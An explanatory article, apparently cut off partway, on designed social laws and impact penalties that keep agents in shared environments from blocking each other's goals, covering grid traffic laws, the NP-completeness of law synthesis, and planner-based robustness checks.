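# Designed social laws and impact penalties: keeping agents from blocking each other's goals

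## Agents that get in each other's way, and two ways to prevent it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a computer program or a person. When several agents share an environment, one can reach its goal in a way that prevents another from reaching its own, even if the goals are unrelated. Researchers have developed two remedies that need no central controller and little bargaining between agents. A *social law* is a set of restrictions, fixed before the agents act, on which actions they may take in which circumstances. An *impact penalty*, technically called impact regularization, lowers a single agent's reward in proportion to its *side effects*, meaning the changes it causes that are not part of its stated objective.

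In a house shared by people and robots, with only one screwdriver, a robot is told to put up a shelf. It takes the screwdriver from the workbench, puts up the shelf and stops with the screwdriver still in its gripper. Its orders mentioned only the shelf, so the job is complete, but a tenant who wants to fix a loose door handle now can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler version of this case, in which a robot's plan ends with the robot holding the screwdriver. This may suit the robot, but it is bad for everyone else who needs one.

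This is *interference*, where one agent's actions make another agent's plan fail or its goal unreachable. A small gain for one agent can mean a large loss for another. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) simulated two agents that shared one key and each had to make a box in a locked factory. Each agent lost a point for every step it took. When the first agent left with the key, it finished on −24 and the second on −123, which included a 100-point loss for never being able to make its box. When the first agent dropped the key off on its way out, the scores were −25 and −33. An agent that considers only its own score will therefore keep the key to save one point, even though the other agent loses 90 more points as a result.

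### Neither enemies nor teammates

Nobody in the house attacked anyone, and the robot would have done the same thing in an empty building, so screening agents for ill will does not prevent the problem.

The shelf and the door handle are both one-agent jobs, and nobody refused to help. Some jobs need joint effort, such as lifting the objects that Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) mention in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, which take two robots. Here, the tenant only needs the robot to put the screwdriver back on the bench. The agents have different goals and need only stay out of each other's way. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, describe such problems as ones that "do not require cooperation, but do require coordination".

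Agents often clash because their plans conflict, even though their goals are compatible. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the example of a married couple with one car and two workplaces. If either spouse were the only agent, the best plan would be to take the car. They cannot both take it separately, but both can still get to work if he drives her to her office and then continues to his own, which makes the trip longer.

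Some goals conflict under any arrangement. If one guest at a birthday party wants the whole cake, that guest and the others who want cake cannot all be satisfied. Moses and Tennenholtz's *Artificial Social Systems* therefore limits which goals a system has to protect. The system must let anyone who wants a piece of cake get one, but it does not have to let anyone eat the whole cake or hurt another agent.

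### A rule for everyone, or a penalty for one

Whoever runs the house could set a rule, before any robot starts work, that no agent may finish a job with a shared tool in hand. Every agent then plans within the rule and counts on the others to do the same. In an example from Moses and Tennenholtz, an agent that wants a glass of water joins the queue for the sink instead of walking straight up and turning on the tap, so even a slow or weak agent gets its water on a busy day. Such a law rules out some of each agent's plans but makes the other agents predictable. It can easily rule out too much. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but also stop every robot from reaching its destination. Designers therefore want a *useful law*, one under which every agent can still reach each goal it may be given, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume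 *compliance*, meaning that the agents do obey the law, and leave the damage that rogue agents could do as an open question.

An impact penalty changes the robot's objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over because its objective gives the vase no weight. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but no designer can list every such object in a house. The paper therefore suggests penalising change to the environment in general, which would encourage the robot to do the job in ways that disturb little else. With a suitable penalty, the robot in the house loses more by leaving the workbench bare than by going back to it.

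Penalizing change is only a proxy for preventing harm to the interests of others. As the same paper puts it, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, a husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife happens to clear it for him when she drives the car to a baseball game. A penalty on all change would count that side effect against her. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how to measure side effects and which *baseline* (the state of the world that counts as "no change") to measure them against.

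A social law requires someone with authority over all the agents, and it requires the agents to obey, whereas an impact penalty requires neither. Klassen and colleagues compare their penalised agent to someone who shares a kitchen with roommates, cooks their own dinner and tries to leave the kitchen usable for whoever comes next. The agent does not negotiate with the others or assume that they will cooperate, but it protects them only to the extent that its penalty captures what they need.

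### Why not a central controller, or negotiation on the spot?

There are two more obvious solutions, and Shoham and Tennenholtz considered both before they proposed laws.

One way to keep robots from getting in each other's way is to have a single programmer write the behaviour of every robot and work out all the interactions. One objection is that a single person rarely controls all the agents. A Stanford project of the time planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually, much as they used their workstations. The set of agents also changes, and nobody wants to reprogram all the robots each time one arrives or leaves. Even a programmer who controlled every robot would still need a way to coordinate them. Moses and Tennenholtz add that under central control, communication, synchronisation and processing all grow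 dramatically with the number of agents and tasks, and everything depends on the central element staying up.

The opposite solution is to let everyone program freely and resolve conflicts as they occur. Two robots on a collision course might appeal to a traffic controller, or they might negotiate and each move a little to the right. Without constraints set in advance, the controller may receive more appeals than it can handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. Negotiation can also be computationally hard. Moses and Tennenholtz proved that a general version of the problem of finding an acceptable compromise is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Agents that can run into arbitrary conflicts will therefore sometimes meet one they have no time to resolve. A designer who works before the robots start has more time and computing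 power, and can also change the surroundings, for instance by adding a traffic light.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's middle way is the rule of the road. If every robot keeps to the right of its path, robots avoid head-on collisions without having to ask or bargain. Shoham and Tennenholtz treat the two rejected solutions as the ends of a scale, from a law that dictates every move (total central control) to an empty law (total freedom). They wanted to reduce the need for controllers and negotiation, not abolish them. Moses and Tennenholtz likewise keep negotiation for conflicts that no one foresaw, or that take more effort to prevent than to settle.

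Zlotkin and Rosenschein, who work on negotiation, agreed that social laws save effort while the agents are running, but pointed out that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. This is a serious objection when rival companies build the agents. It doesn't apply to the keep-right rule, but only because driving on the left is also bad for the driver who does it.

### Where the two lines of work began

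Social laws came out of multi-agent planning, the study of how several agents can make and carry out plans in one environment. Karpas and colleagues trace the planning side of the idea to a 1989 paper by Tennenholtz and Moses. Shoham and Tennenholtz's journal received their article in January 1992 and published it in 1995. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to environments where actions have uncertain results.

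Research on impact penalties comes from AI safety and began about 25 years after research on social laws. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical research problems in 2016, and proposals for penalties soon followed. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) cites three: Armstrong and Levinstein in 2017, Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, and Turner and colleagues in 2019. The two lines of research seem to have had little contact. *Be Considerate* does not mention social laws in its survey of earlier work, and the survey by Fernandez and colleagues does not mention impact penalties. The two lines can still be compared because they share formal tools.

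### Describing the house so that a computer can plan in it

A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, in the simplest case by listing the facts that are true. An *action* turns one state into another. A *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the shelf is up". A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal is met.

The standard notation for actions comes from STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can take it), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. When a robot goes from *a* to *b*, the action deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *b*". Every fact that the action does not name stays as it was, so nobody has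 to write down that the furniture keeps still while the robot walks. The shelf job needs three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take screwdriver | screwdriver on bench | robot has screwdriver | screwdriver on bench |
| Put up shelf | robot has screwdriver | shelf is up | nothing |
| Return screwdriver | robot has screwdriver | screwdriver on bench | robot has screwdriver |

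The robot's shortest plan is to take the screwdriver and put up the shelf. These two actions achieve the robot's goal but leave "screwdriver on bench" deleted. The tenant's own "take screwdriver" action requires that fact, and no action available to the tenant can restore it, so the tenant cannot reach their goal. If the robot adds a third action, returning the screwdriver, the tenant's goal becomes reachable again. The tenant's plan will still fail if they come to the bench while the robot is busy with the shelf, but this only delays their goal.

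STRIPS actions always work, and a goal either holds or does not. For uncertain results and for better and worse outcomes, researchers use a *Markov decision process*. It has states and actions as before, plus a probability for each state that an action might lead to, and a *reward*, a number the agent receives at each step. A *policy* says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward one step further off counts γ times as much. Under the best possible policy the value V* of a state s satisfies

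$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for action a and P(s,a,s') is the probability that a leads to state s'. In words, the agent picks the action with the best sum of reward now and discounted value later.

In a two-by-two grid, a blue agent starts in the northwest corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the southeast corner, two moves away. With γ = 0.9, a cell next to the goal has value 1 and the starting cell has value 0.9. If a move fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was, the value V of a cell next to the goal satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, which gives about 0.98.

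So far the blue agent has planned as if it were alone on the grid. It has been solving its *single-agent projection*, the planning problem an agent faces if it treats the others as absent or as following a fixed default. In the STRIPS version, Karpas and colleagues keep the facts and the starting state but drop the other agents' actions and goals. Fernandez and colleagues let the other agents follow a default policy, usually doing nothing. The projection is useful because it leaves far fewer moves to consider. Ten agents with four moves each have 4¹⁰ joint moves at every step, over a million, while an agent planning in its projection considers four.

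An agent's plan can fail because other agents are moving too. Fernandez and colleagues put a red agent in the southeast corner of the grid and give it the northwest corner as its goal. If both agents enter the same cell, they collide and earn nothing. When each plans without considering the other, it has two equally short routes and no reason to prefer either. Blue can begin by going east or south, and red by going north or west. Two of the four combinations end in a collision on the first move. A law that permits only clockwise moves leaves each agent one route, east then south for blue and west then north for red, so both reach their goals without colliding.

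## Laws designed in advance: what makes one useful and how hard it is to find

On a two-by-two grid, a designer can verify the clockwise rule by checking every combination of moves by hand. A warehouse is much larger, and its robots receive unpredictable new destinations all day. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for that setting and proved how long a robot needs to reach its destination under each. They then asked how hard it is to find a useful law for an arbitrary environment.

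### Robots on a grid

The warehouse is an n-by-n grid with m robots, where m is less than n. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1. The law must prevent all collisions and still let every robot reach every cell.

The agents' perception limits what a law can require. A law against littering, for example, assumes that people can recognise litter and tell which places are public. Shoham and Tennenholtz began with robots that cannot sense each other. Traffic Law 1 sends them all round one loop. They go left along the even rows and right along the odd rows, drop down a row at the end of each, and return to the top by the rightmost column. Every robot moves one cell at every step, so the gaps between them never close and they never collide.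 The loop passes through all n² cells, so every robot eventually reaches its destination. With n = 100 the loop has 10,000 cells, and a robot whose destination is the cell just behind it must make 9,999 moves. The law also dictates every move, which is the extreme that Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted to avoid.

Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do better. If they took turns to move, though, ten robots would each need about 1,000 steps for a trip that takes a lone robot 100. Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that simple traffic rules, such as giving way to whoever comes from the right, soon lead to deadlock, where robots block each other permanently.

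In a recent experiment, described in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Slezák, Mestek and Barták had simulated agents follow their shortest paths and apply a priority-to-the-right law whenever another agent came close. On an empty 32-by-32 grid, the law prevented all collisions, but with 50 agents only 84% of the runs finished. The rest ended in deadlock, typically because two agents kept making the same evasive move at the same time. When the law instead required agents to stay put half the time, chosen at random, every run finished. With ten agents, total travel was only 6% above the optimum, although agents in this test vanished on arrival and so never blocked anyone afterwards. The random version still doesn't guarantee that agents reach their goals, since Slezák and colleagues also show an arrangement of two agents that it cannot resolve.

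Traffic Law 2 does come with a guarantee. It lays a coarse grid of roads over the cells, with blocks 2m cells wide between the roads. The roads are one-way, in alternating directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and a robot on a column wins a tie. A robot may switch between rows and columns at most k times, for a small constant k, before it enters the block that contains its destination.

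Inside the block, the robot drives along the bottom row to the right-hand corner and waits there for 2n + ckm time units, which gives the other robots time to finish their trips. It then crosses to the top left corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps. No shorter route exists, so every step must go up or left, but the robot chooses the order and can pass through whichever cell it needs. A robot that set off earlier always has fewer steps left than one that set off later, so the two can never be in the same cell.

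Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that robots under this law never collide, and that a goal a lone robot could reach in t steps takes at most t + 2n + o(n) steps. The o(n) term covers delays that become negligible compared with n as the grid grows. If we ignore it, a destination 100 steps away on the 100-by-100 grid takes at most 300 steps, and the farthest destination, 198 steps away, takes at most 398.

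The proof assumes that m = O(√n), so the number of robots grows no faster than a constant times √n. If that constant is 1, the 100-by-100 grid can have up to ten robots, and its blocks are 20 cells wide.

The ignored term can matter on a grid of realistic size. In *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, Southey simulated a slightly modified Traffic Law 2 with eight robots on a 48-by-48 grid for ten million steps. When all the robots obeyed the law, none collided, and they took 158 steps on average to reach a goal. Two random cells on such a grid are about 32 steps apart, so t + 2n is only about 128.

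Much of the delay that Shoham and Tennenholtz allow for is the long wait inside the block. A waiting robot can switch off its engine, so on long trips it uses little more energy than it would alone. If stopping and starting takes little energy, the designer can drop the wait. Under the resulting law, which they call Traffic Law 3, a trip takes about ct steps, or 150 instead of 300 when c is 1.5. They conclude that building robots that accelerate quickly and with little energy may be more important than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

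Traffic Law 5, meant for larger fleets, treats the whole grid as one block. Robots cross it from the bottom right to the top left, then return along the top row and down the right-hand column. A full circuit takes 4n steps and requires no sensing.

| Law | Must robots sense neighbours? | Number of robots | Time to reach a goal | Goal 100 steps away, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | no | fewer than n | up to n² | up to 9,999 |
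| Traffic Law 2 | yes | order √n | t + 2n + o(n) | 300 |
| Traffic Law 3 | yes | order √n | about ct | 150 if c = 1.5 |
| Traffic Law 5 | no | fewer than n | up to 4n | up to 400 |

Traffic Law 5 works less well for a robot with several destinations, which may be unable to visit them all in one crossing and then has to go round again. Pietracaprina and Pucci (1998), in *Optimal deterministic protocols for mobile robots on a grid*, later found a method for far more crowded grids, where the robots can occupy a fixed share of the cells. With their method, a robot with d destinations reaches them all in a number of steps proportional to n√d, and the researchers proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

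### What counts as a useful law

People designed all of these laws by hand for one kind of floor. A general method would take a description of the agents and their possible goals and produce a law. Shoham and Tennenholtz set out a model for this in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed it further in their 1995 article.

In the model, a *constraint* is a pair (a, φ) that forbids the agent from taking action a in any state where condition φ is true. A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action. One example of a possible law requires robots to return public tools to their places. In the house with one screwdriver, the constraint would pair the action "finish the job" with the condition "robot has screwdriver".

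The model also needs a way to predict what an action will do. When a car turns left at a junction, the result depends on the other cars. A designer could list the position and move of every other car, which gives an exact prediction but requires a great deal of information. The designer could also ignore the other cars and predict "either the car completes the turn or it crashes", which is true but useless for planning. Shoham and Tennenholtz chose an option in between, a *transition function* T(s, a, L) that takes the current state s, the action a and the law L in force, and gives the set of possible next states. Given suitable traffic rules, it can predict that the car will complete the turn.

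The function has two properties. If L forbids a in state s, the set is empty. If a law L′ is at least as strict as L, then

$$T(s,a,L') \subseteq T(s,a,L)$$

so a stricter law never adds to the things that might happen.

The designer also chooses *focal states*, the situations an agent may start from or be asked to reach. A *legal plan* assigns to each state an action that the law permits there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, some legal plan is certain to take the agent from s₁ to s₂, whichever of the possible outcomes occurs at each step. Other agents can affect those outcomes, so the plan has to work whatever they do within the law.

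A ban on all movement fails this test because it is too strict, but a law can also fail because it is too loose. If cars may enter a junction whenever they like, no driver has a plan that is sure to get them across safely. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a law between these extremes the *golden mean problem*.

They also state a version of it for agents that can succeed to different degrees. Each agent picks a strategy, and a payoff between 0 and 1 measures how well the combined strategies serve its goal. The designer sets a minimum payoff ε and looks for a set of permitted strategies. For each acceptable goal, the set must contain a strategy that earns at least ε no matter which permitted strategies the other agents choose. Several sets may meet this condition.

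A constraint that keeps one goal reachable can make another unreachable, so a designer can't find a useful law simply by adding constraints until agents stop blocking each other.

### Why finding a useful law is hard

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem of finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is *NP-complete*. They did this by showing that anyone who could solve it quickly could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a well-known puzzle in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, and the puzzle is to make every variable true or false so that each clause has at least one true alternative. Here is a formula with two clauses:

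(x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

It becomes a problem about laws if an agent has to get from state 1 to state 3 by way of state 2. The first clause governs the step from 1 to 2, and the second the step from 2 to 3. Each alternative in a clause becomes an action, which works only if the law bans its opposite. For example, driving east along a narrow corridor is sure to work only if nobody may drive west. In this construction, a law either bans an action everywhere or permits it everywhere.

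| Action | Moves the agent | Works only if the law bans |
|---|---|---|
| x | from 1 to 2 | not-x |
| y | from 1 to 2 | not-y |
| not-z | from 1 to 2 | z |
| not-x | from 2 to 3 | x |
| not-y | from 2 to 3 | y |
| z | from 2 to 3 | not-z |
| reset | from any state to 1 | (no condition) |

The focal states are 1 and 3. The agent can always return to state 1 with the reset, so a law is useful if it lets the agent get from 1 to 3.

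Suppose the law bans the actions not-x and y. In state 1 the agent takes action x, which works because not-x is illegal. In state 2 it takes action not-y, which works because y is illegal, and it arrives in state 3. These two bans correspond to making x true and y false, which satisfies both clauses whatever the value of z.

Suppose a designer tries to rely on x for the first step and not-x for the second. Action x works only if the law bans not-x, and not-x works only if the law bans x, so the law would have to ban both, and the agent could take neither. The actions that carry an agent from 1 to 3 therefore never contradict each other, and they always give a way to satisfy the formula. A useful law exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

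The same construction works for any number of clauses. Three variables allow eight combinations of true and false, which a person can check by hand, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰. A fast general method for finding useful laws would have to work on these large cases too.

Moses and Tennenholtz point out that NP-completeness also has an advantage, because proposed solutions to problems in NP are quick to check. Given a proposed law and a plan for each goal, a computer can verify in reasonable time that the plans work. Designers can therefore work by trial and error or have a program generate the guesses. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that a law needs to be found only once, whereas agents make plans all the time.

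### What NP-complete means in 2026

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of NP-complete problems can each be translated into the others, so either all of them have efficient solutions or none does. An efficient solution runs in *polynomial time*, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether NP-complete problems have such solutions is the P versus NP question, which is still open as of December 2026, so calling a problem NP-complete does not mean that it needs exponential time.

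Many running times fall between polynomial and exponential. The exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, states that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October 2026 with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. So 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem that Shoham and Tennenholtz used to prove law-finding hard, does not need exponential time.

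This does not automatically make laws easier to find. The proof above translates 3-SAT into a problem about laws, but to use the new methods, someone would have to translate the problem about laws into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such translations add too many variables for other famous problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, so the result gives nothing new for them.

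The new methods are also no faster in practice so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### When the problem becomes easy

The hardness result covers every possible environment, including ones that nobody would build. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore looked for restrictions that would make the problem tractable. They first limited how many transitions can change any given state to about log n, where n now stands for the number of states an agent can be in. This bounded problem is still NP-complete. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if three further conditions all hold:

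1. The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
2. Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states, so that nothing on the way is left to chance.
3. Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that takes at most about log n / log log n steps.

If any one of these is missing, and nothing else replaces it, the problem is NP-complete again.

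The conditions work because they leave few enough routes for a computer to list. For an agent with n = 65,536 states, log n is 16 and log log n is 4 (in base 2), so a plan has about four steps with about 16 options at each. That gives about 16⁴ routes, or 65,536, the same as the number of states. For each route, the computer records which actions it uses and which bans it relies on. It then searches for a set of routes, one for each pair of focal states, in which no route relies on a ban that blocks another route. With only a few focal states, it can check every combination.

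Four steps is a very short plan in a world of 65,536 states. Shoham and Tennenholtz expected the conditions to be reasonable in some applications but did not say which. Their own warehouse does not meet these conditions. Any cell can be a destination, so the number of focal states and the length of the longest trip both grow with the grid. On the 100-by-100 grid, the longest trip takes 198 steps, while log n / log log n is less than 4.

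They also found the problem tractable for some agents made of separate parts, such as a robot whose state consists of its location, the direction it faces and the position of its arm. The number of parts must be at most about log n, each part must have only a few possible states, and only a few laws can affect how any part changes. For example, a rule about closing windows doesn't affect where a robot ends up when it drives forward. These *modular* agents have few enough possible laws that a computer can list and test them all in polynomial time.

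A designer who knows the shape of the environment may not need to search for a law. In *Determination of social laws for multi-agent mobilization*, Onn and Tennenholtz (1997) gave a fast procedure for designing one for any road network that stays connected when any single junction is closed. The procedure numbers the junctions and makes the roads one-way, from lower numbers to higher ones, with a way back from the highest number to the lowest. It also fixes the speed on each road so that a robot always reaches, for example, junction 5 exactly five time units after leaving the start, whichever route it takes.

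The robots enter one time unit apart, so no two are ever in the same place at once, even though they cannot see each other. On a network shaped like the edges of a cube, with roads of equal length, up to six robots can circulate this way, and a full round takes six time units. The time needed to compute such a law grows only in proportion to the number of roads. The result does not cover a warehouse with a dead-end aisle, because closing the entrance cuts off the rest of the aisle.

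### What the designer has to assume

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents have the same possible states and actions and are subject to the same law. They make this assumption mostly for convenience, and they say their results do not depend on it. A result from Moses and Tennenholtz supports this claim. In their model, each agent has its own states and restrictions, and finding a law is still NP-complete, even with only two agents.

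Shoham and Tennenholtz found two other assumptions harder to give up: that every agent obeys the law, and that the designer knows in advance what the agents are like and they stay that way. Traffic Law 2 relies on the second assumption because the width of its blocks and the length of its waits depend on the number of robots. A designer who has planned for ten robots cannot simply add an eleventh. Planning for the largest possible fleet would solve this, but every robot would then have to wait longer, even when the building is nearly empty. For systems that change too much to plan for, Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether the agents could arrive at a law themselves by trial and error.

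## Checking a law for conflicts and searching for a better one

A designer working by trial and error needs to find out what is wrong with each proposed law. Karpas and colleagues automated this check in 2017. Their method takes a STRIPS description of the environment with the proposed law built in and passes it to a *planner*, a general-purpose program that searches for plans. If the law has a gap, the planner returns a sequence of moves in which the agents interfere with each other. The designer can then revise the law and run the check again. Later programs search for a law without a designer's help.

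### What a robust law guarantees

A useful law guarantees each agent at least one plan that works, but the agent may have to figure out which one. Under a *robust law*, plans that each agent makes as if it were alone still succeed when the agents carry them out together.

Suppose two robots have to swap ends of a building, and a law gives each robot its own corridor and leaves a third, narrow corridor open to both. The law is useful because each robot can always get through its own corridor. It isn't robust, because a robot that plans as if it were alone may take the third corridor and meet the other robot coming the opposite way. Closing the third corridor makes the law robust.

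Agents under a robust law only need to solve their single-agent projections. Karpas and colleagues argue that the purpose of a good law is to spare agents from having to reason about what the others will do.

In their model, each agent settles on a plan before it starts. A *scheduler* then decides, one move at a time, which agent acts next. The designer has no control over this order, so the test assumes the worst possible one. Karpas and colleagues define two kinds of robustness, which differ in what they assume about the other agents:

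- *Rational robustness* assumes that every agent pursues its own goal. A law has this property if any combination of plans that work alone also works together, in every possible order.
- *Adversarial robustness* assumes that the other agents may do anything the law permits, even if they give up their own goals to obstruct someone.

For example, a law might tell agents to wait for a shared tool and to put it back before they finish. If all agents carry out their plans, they always return the tool, so the law can be rationally robust. It isn't adversarially robust, because an agent could pick up the tool and then do nothing.

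A law that withstands obstruction also works among agents that pursue their own goals, so adversarial robustness implies rational robustness. A program that tests for rational robustness can also test for adversarial robustness. To check whether the other agents could obstruct a particular agent, the designer merges the others into a single agent whose goal is always met, so it can take any legal action. The designer then runs the test for rational robustness on these two agents, and repeats the process for every agent in the system.

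### Laws that tell agents to wait

A law in this model can remove actions, add preconditions to them or change the agents' goals. It can also mark a precondition as a *waiting condition*, which makes the agent wait until the condition is true. Without one, an agent that plans to drive into a junction will try to do so even if the light is red, and its plan will fail. If the green light is a waiting condition, the agent stops at the red light and drives on when it turns green.

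A waiting condition only makes sense if the agent can detect it and another agent can bring it about. A robot that waits to be at the door before moving away from it will wait forever unless another agent carries it there.

Waiting prevents many collisions but makes deadlock possible. In this model, a deadlock occurs when at least one agent is waiting and every other agent is either waiting or finished.

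### Turning the test into a planning problem

If two agents have plans of ten actions each, the scheduler can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and each agent may have many plans to choose from. Karpas and colleagues avoid listing all these cases by translating the test into an ordinary planning problem for a single planner, in which the goal is to make the agents fail.

The translation makes one copy of the facts for each agent, plus a shared copy. Each agent's copy tracks what would happen if that agent acted alone, and the shared copy tracks what happens when everyone acts. The planner chooses every agent's actions and their order. It looks for a set of plans that achieves each agent's goal in that agent's own copy but fails in the shared copy.

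In the house with one screwdriver and no law, the planner could find this solution:

| Move | In the agent's own copy | In the shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes screwdriver | works | works |
| Robot puts up shelf | works, goal reached | works |
| Tenant takes screwdriver | works | fails, because the screwdriver is not on the bench |
| Tenant fixes door handle | works, goal reached | does not happen |

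The tenant's own copy still has the screwdriver on the bench, since the robot's actions don't affect it. That copy shows that the tenant had a sensible plan. Without the separate copies, the planner could report failures caused by pointless behaviour, such as an agent blocking someone while on a route that never leads to its own goal.

To track the two kinds of copy, the translation replaces each action with three versions. In the success version, the preconditions hold in both copies and the action changes both. In the failure version, the preconditions hold in the agent's own copy, but at least one is false in the shared copy. The deadlock version applies when an agent is waiting for something that is false in the shared copy and will still be false after all the other agents have finished. If it would become true before then, the agent is only delayed. The translation also compares the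 final state with every agent's goals, in case one agent has undone what another achieved.

Karpas and colleagues proved that this planning problem has a solution exactly when the law is not rationally robust. Any solution is a counterexample that lists the offending moves in order. The proof assumes that each agent can reach its goal alone. The designer has to check this separately, because otherwise a law that bans all movement would pass.

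Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2023), in *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*, later corrected a mistake in how the translation handled waiting. In their version, once an agent is stuck, its remaining actions change only its own copy.

A passing result applies only to one starting state and one goal per agent, whereas Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws cover every destination in the warehouse. Karpas and colleagues say their translation extends easily to agents that arrive at different times, and to cases where the designer knows only a list of each agent's possible goals.

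### Four attempts at a law for a road junction

Karpas and colleagues show how a designer might use the test at a junction where cars arrive from the north, south, east and west and all want to go straight on. The model has twelve locations: two lanes on each side, and the four corners of the junction itself. A car passes through two of these corners on its way across. The designer tries four laws in turn:

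1. With no law, the planner finds that cars can crash in the junction.
2. The designer makes cars wait until the location ahead is clear. This prevents crashes, but the planner finds a deadlock. Four cars can each enter one corner of the junction, and then each waits for the next to move.
3. The designer adds a rule that a car about to enter must give way to a car about to enter from its right. The planner finds another deadlock. If cars are waiting at all four entrances, each of them has a car on its right, so none may go.
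4. The designer keeps the give-way rule only for cars from the north and south, and forbids any car to enter while the junction is blocked. The planner proves that this law is rationally robust.

Each run took a fraction of a second. The final law works because cars from the east and west no longer give way at the entrance, which breaks the circle, and because no car gets stuck halfway after entering. Each car in the model arrives once, so the cars from the north and south eventually get their turn. On a real road, steady traffic from the east and west could keep them waiting indefinitely.

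### Finding a conflict is easier than ruling one out

Karpas and colleagues also ran the test on 66 larger problems from a planning competition. In most of these, robot arms stack blocks, drivers deliver packages or planes carry passengers. The planner solved 63 of them within the five-minute limit, and 47 of those took under a second. The slowest of the 63 took 243 seconds.

These times mostly measure how quickly the planner finds conflicts. The researchers had no reason to think that the competition problems already contained a robust law, so they used a planner designed to find solutions. Proving a law robust is usually harder, because a proof has to rule out every bad sequence of moves, while a counterexample needs only one.

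*Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) developed a more general translation and tested it with and without robust laws. In the plane problems, the law assigned each passenger to one plane. Without the law, the planner found a conflict in 20 problems, typically in about 15 seconds. With the law, it proved robustness in ten problems, typically in about 273 seconds. For agents crossing a grid, the planner found 20 conflicts without a law and completed only six proofs with one.

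### Letting a program search for the law

In the junction example, a person read each counterexample and thought of a better law. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) presents a program that does both. It starts with no restrictions and runs the test. If the planner finds a conflict, the program forbids one more action and tests again. If a series of bans fails, it backtracks and tries others. It stops when it finds a robust law or has shown that none exists.

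A law either permits or forbids each specific action, such as "robot 1 moves from *a* to *b*". An environment with 800 such actions therefore has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible laws, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. The search can use the counterexamples to skip most of them.

Suppose the planner returns a counterexample with 30 actions. If a law permits all 30, the agents can still choose the same plans and run into the same conflict. Every robust law must therefore forbid at least one of them. The program can ignore each of the other 770 actions unless it appears in a later counterexample.

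This shortcut never rules out a robust law. Any robust law that includes all the bans made so far must also forbid at least one of the 30 actions. The program can add that ban next, because the order of the bans doesn't affect the resulting law. The savings multiply with each ban. There are 319,600 ways to forbid two of 800 actions, but if every counterexample has 30 actions, the program considers at most 900 of them.

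The program also discards any law that prevents an agent from reaching its goal, since further bans cannot make the goal reachable again. Given enough time, it is certain to find a robust law that only forbids actions outright, if one exists. It cannot add waiting conditions, so it could not have found the law for the junction.

### What the search found

Nir and colleagues tried several ways to decide which law to test next. *Breadth-first search* tests all the laws with one ban before any with two, so it always finds a law with as few bans as possible. *Depth-first search* keeps adding bans to the same law until it succeeds or gets stuck. Two other methods use a score to choose the most promising law. One ranks laws higher if they forbid actions that have often appeared in counterexamples, with extra weight for actions that came before the failure. The other ranks laws higher if the planner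 needed more effort to find a conflict.

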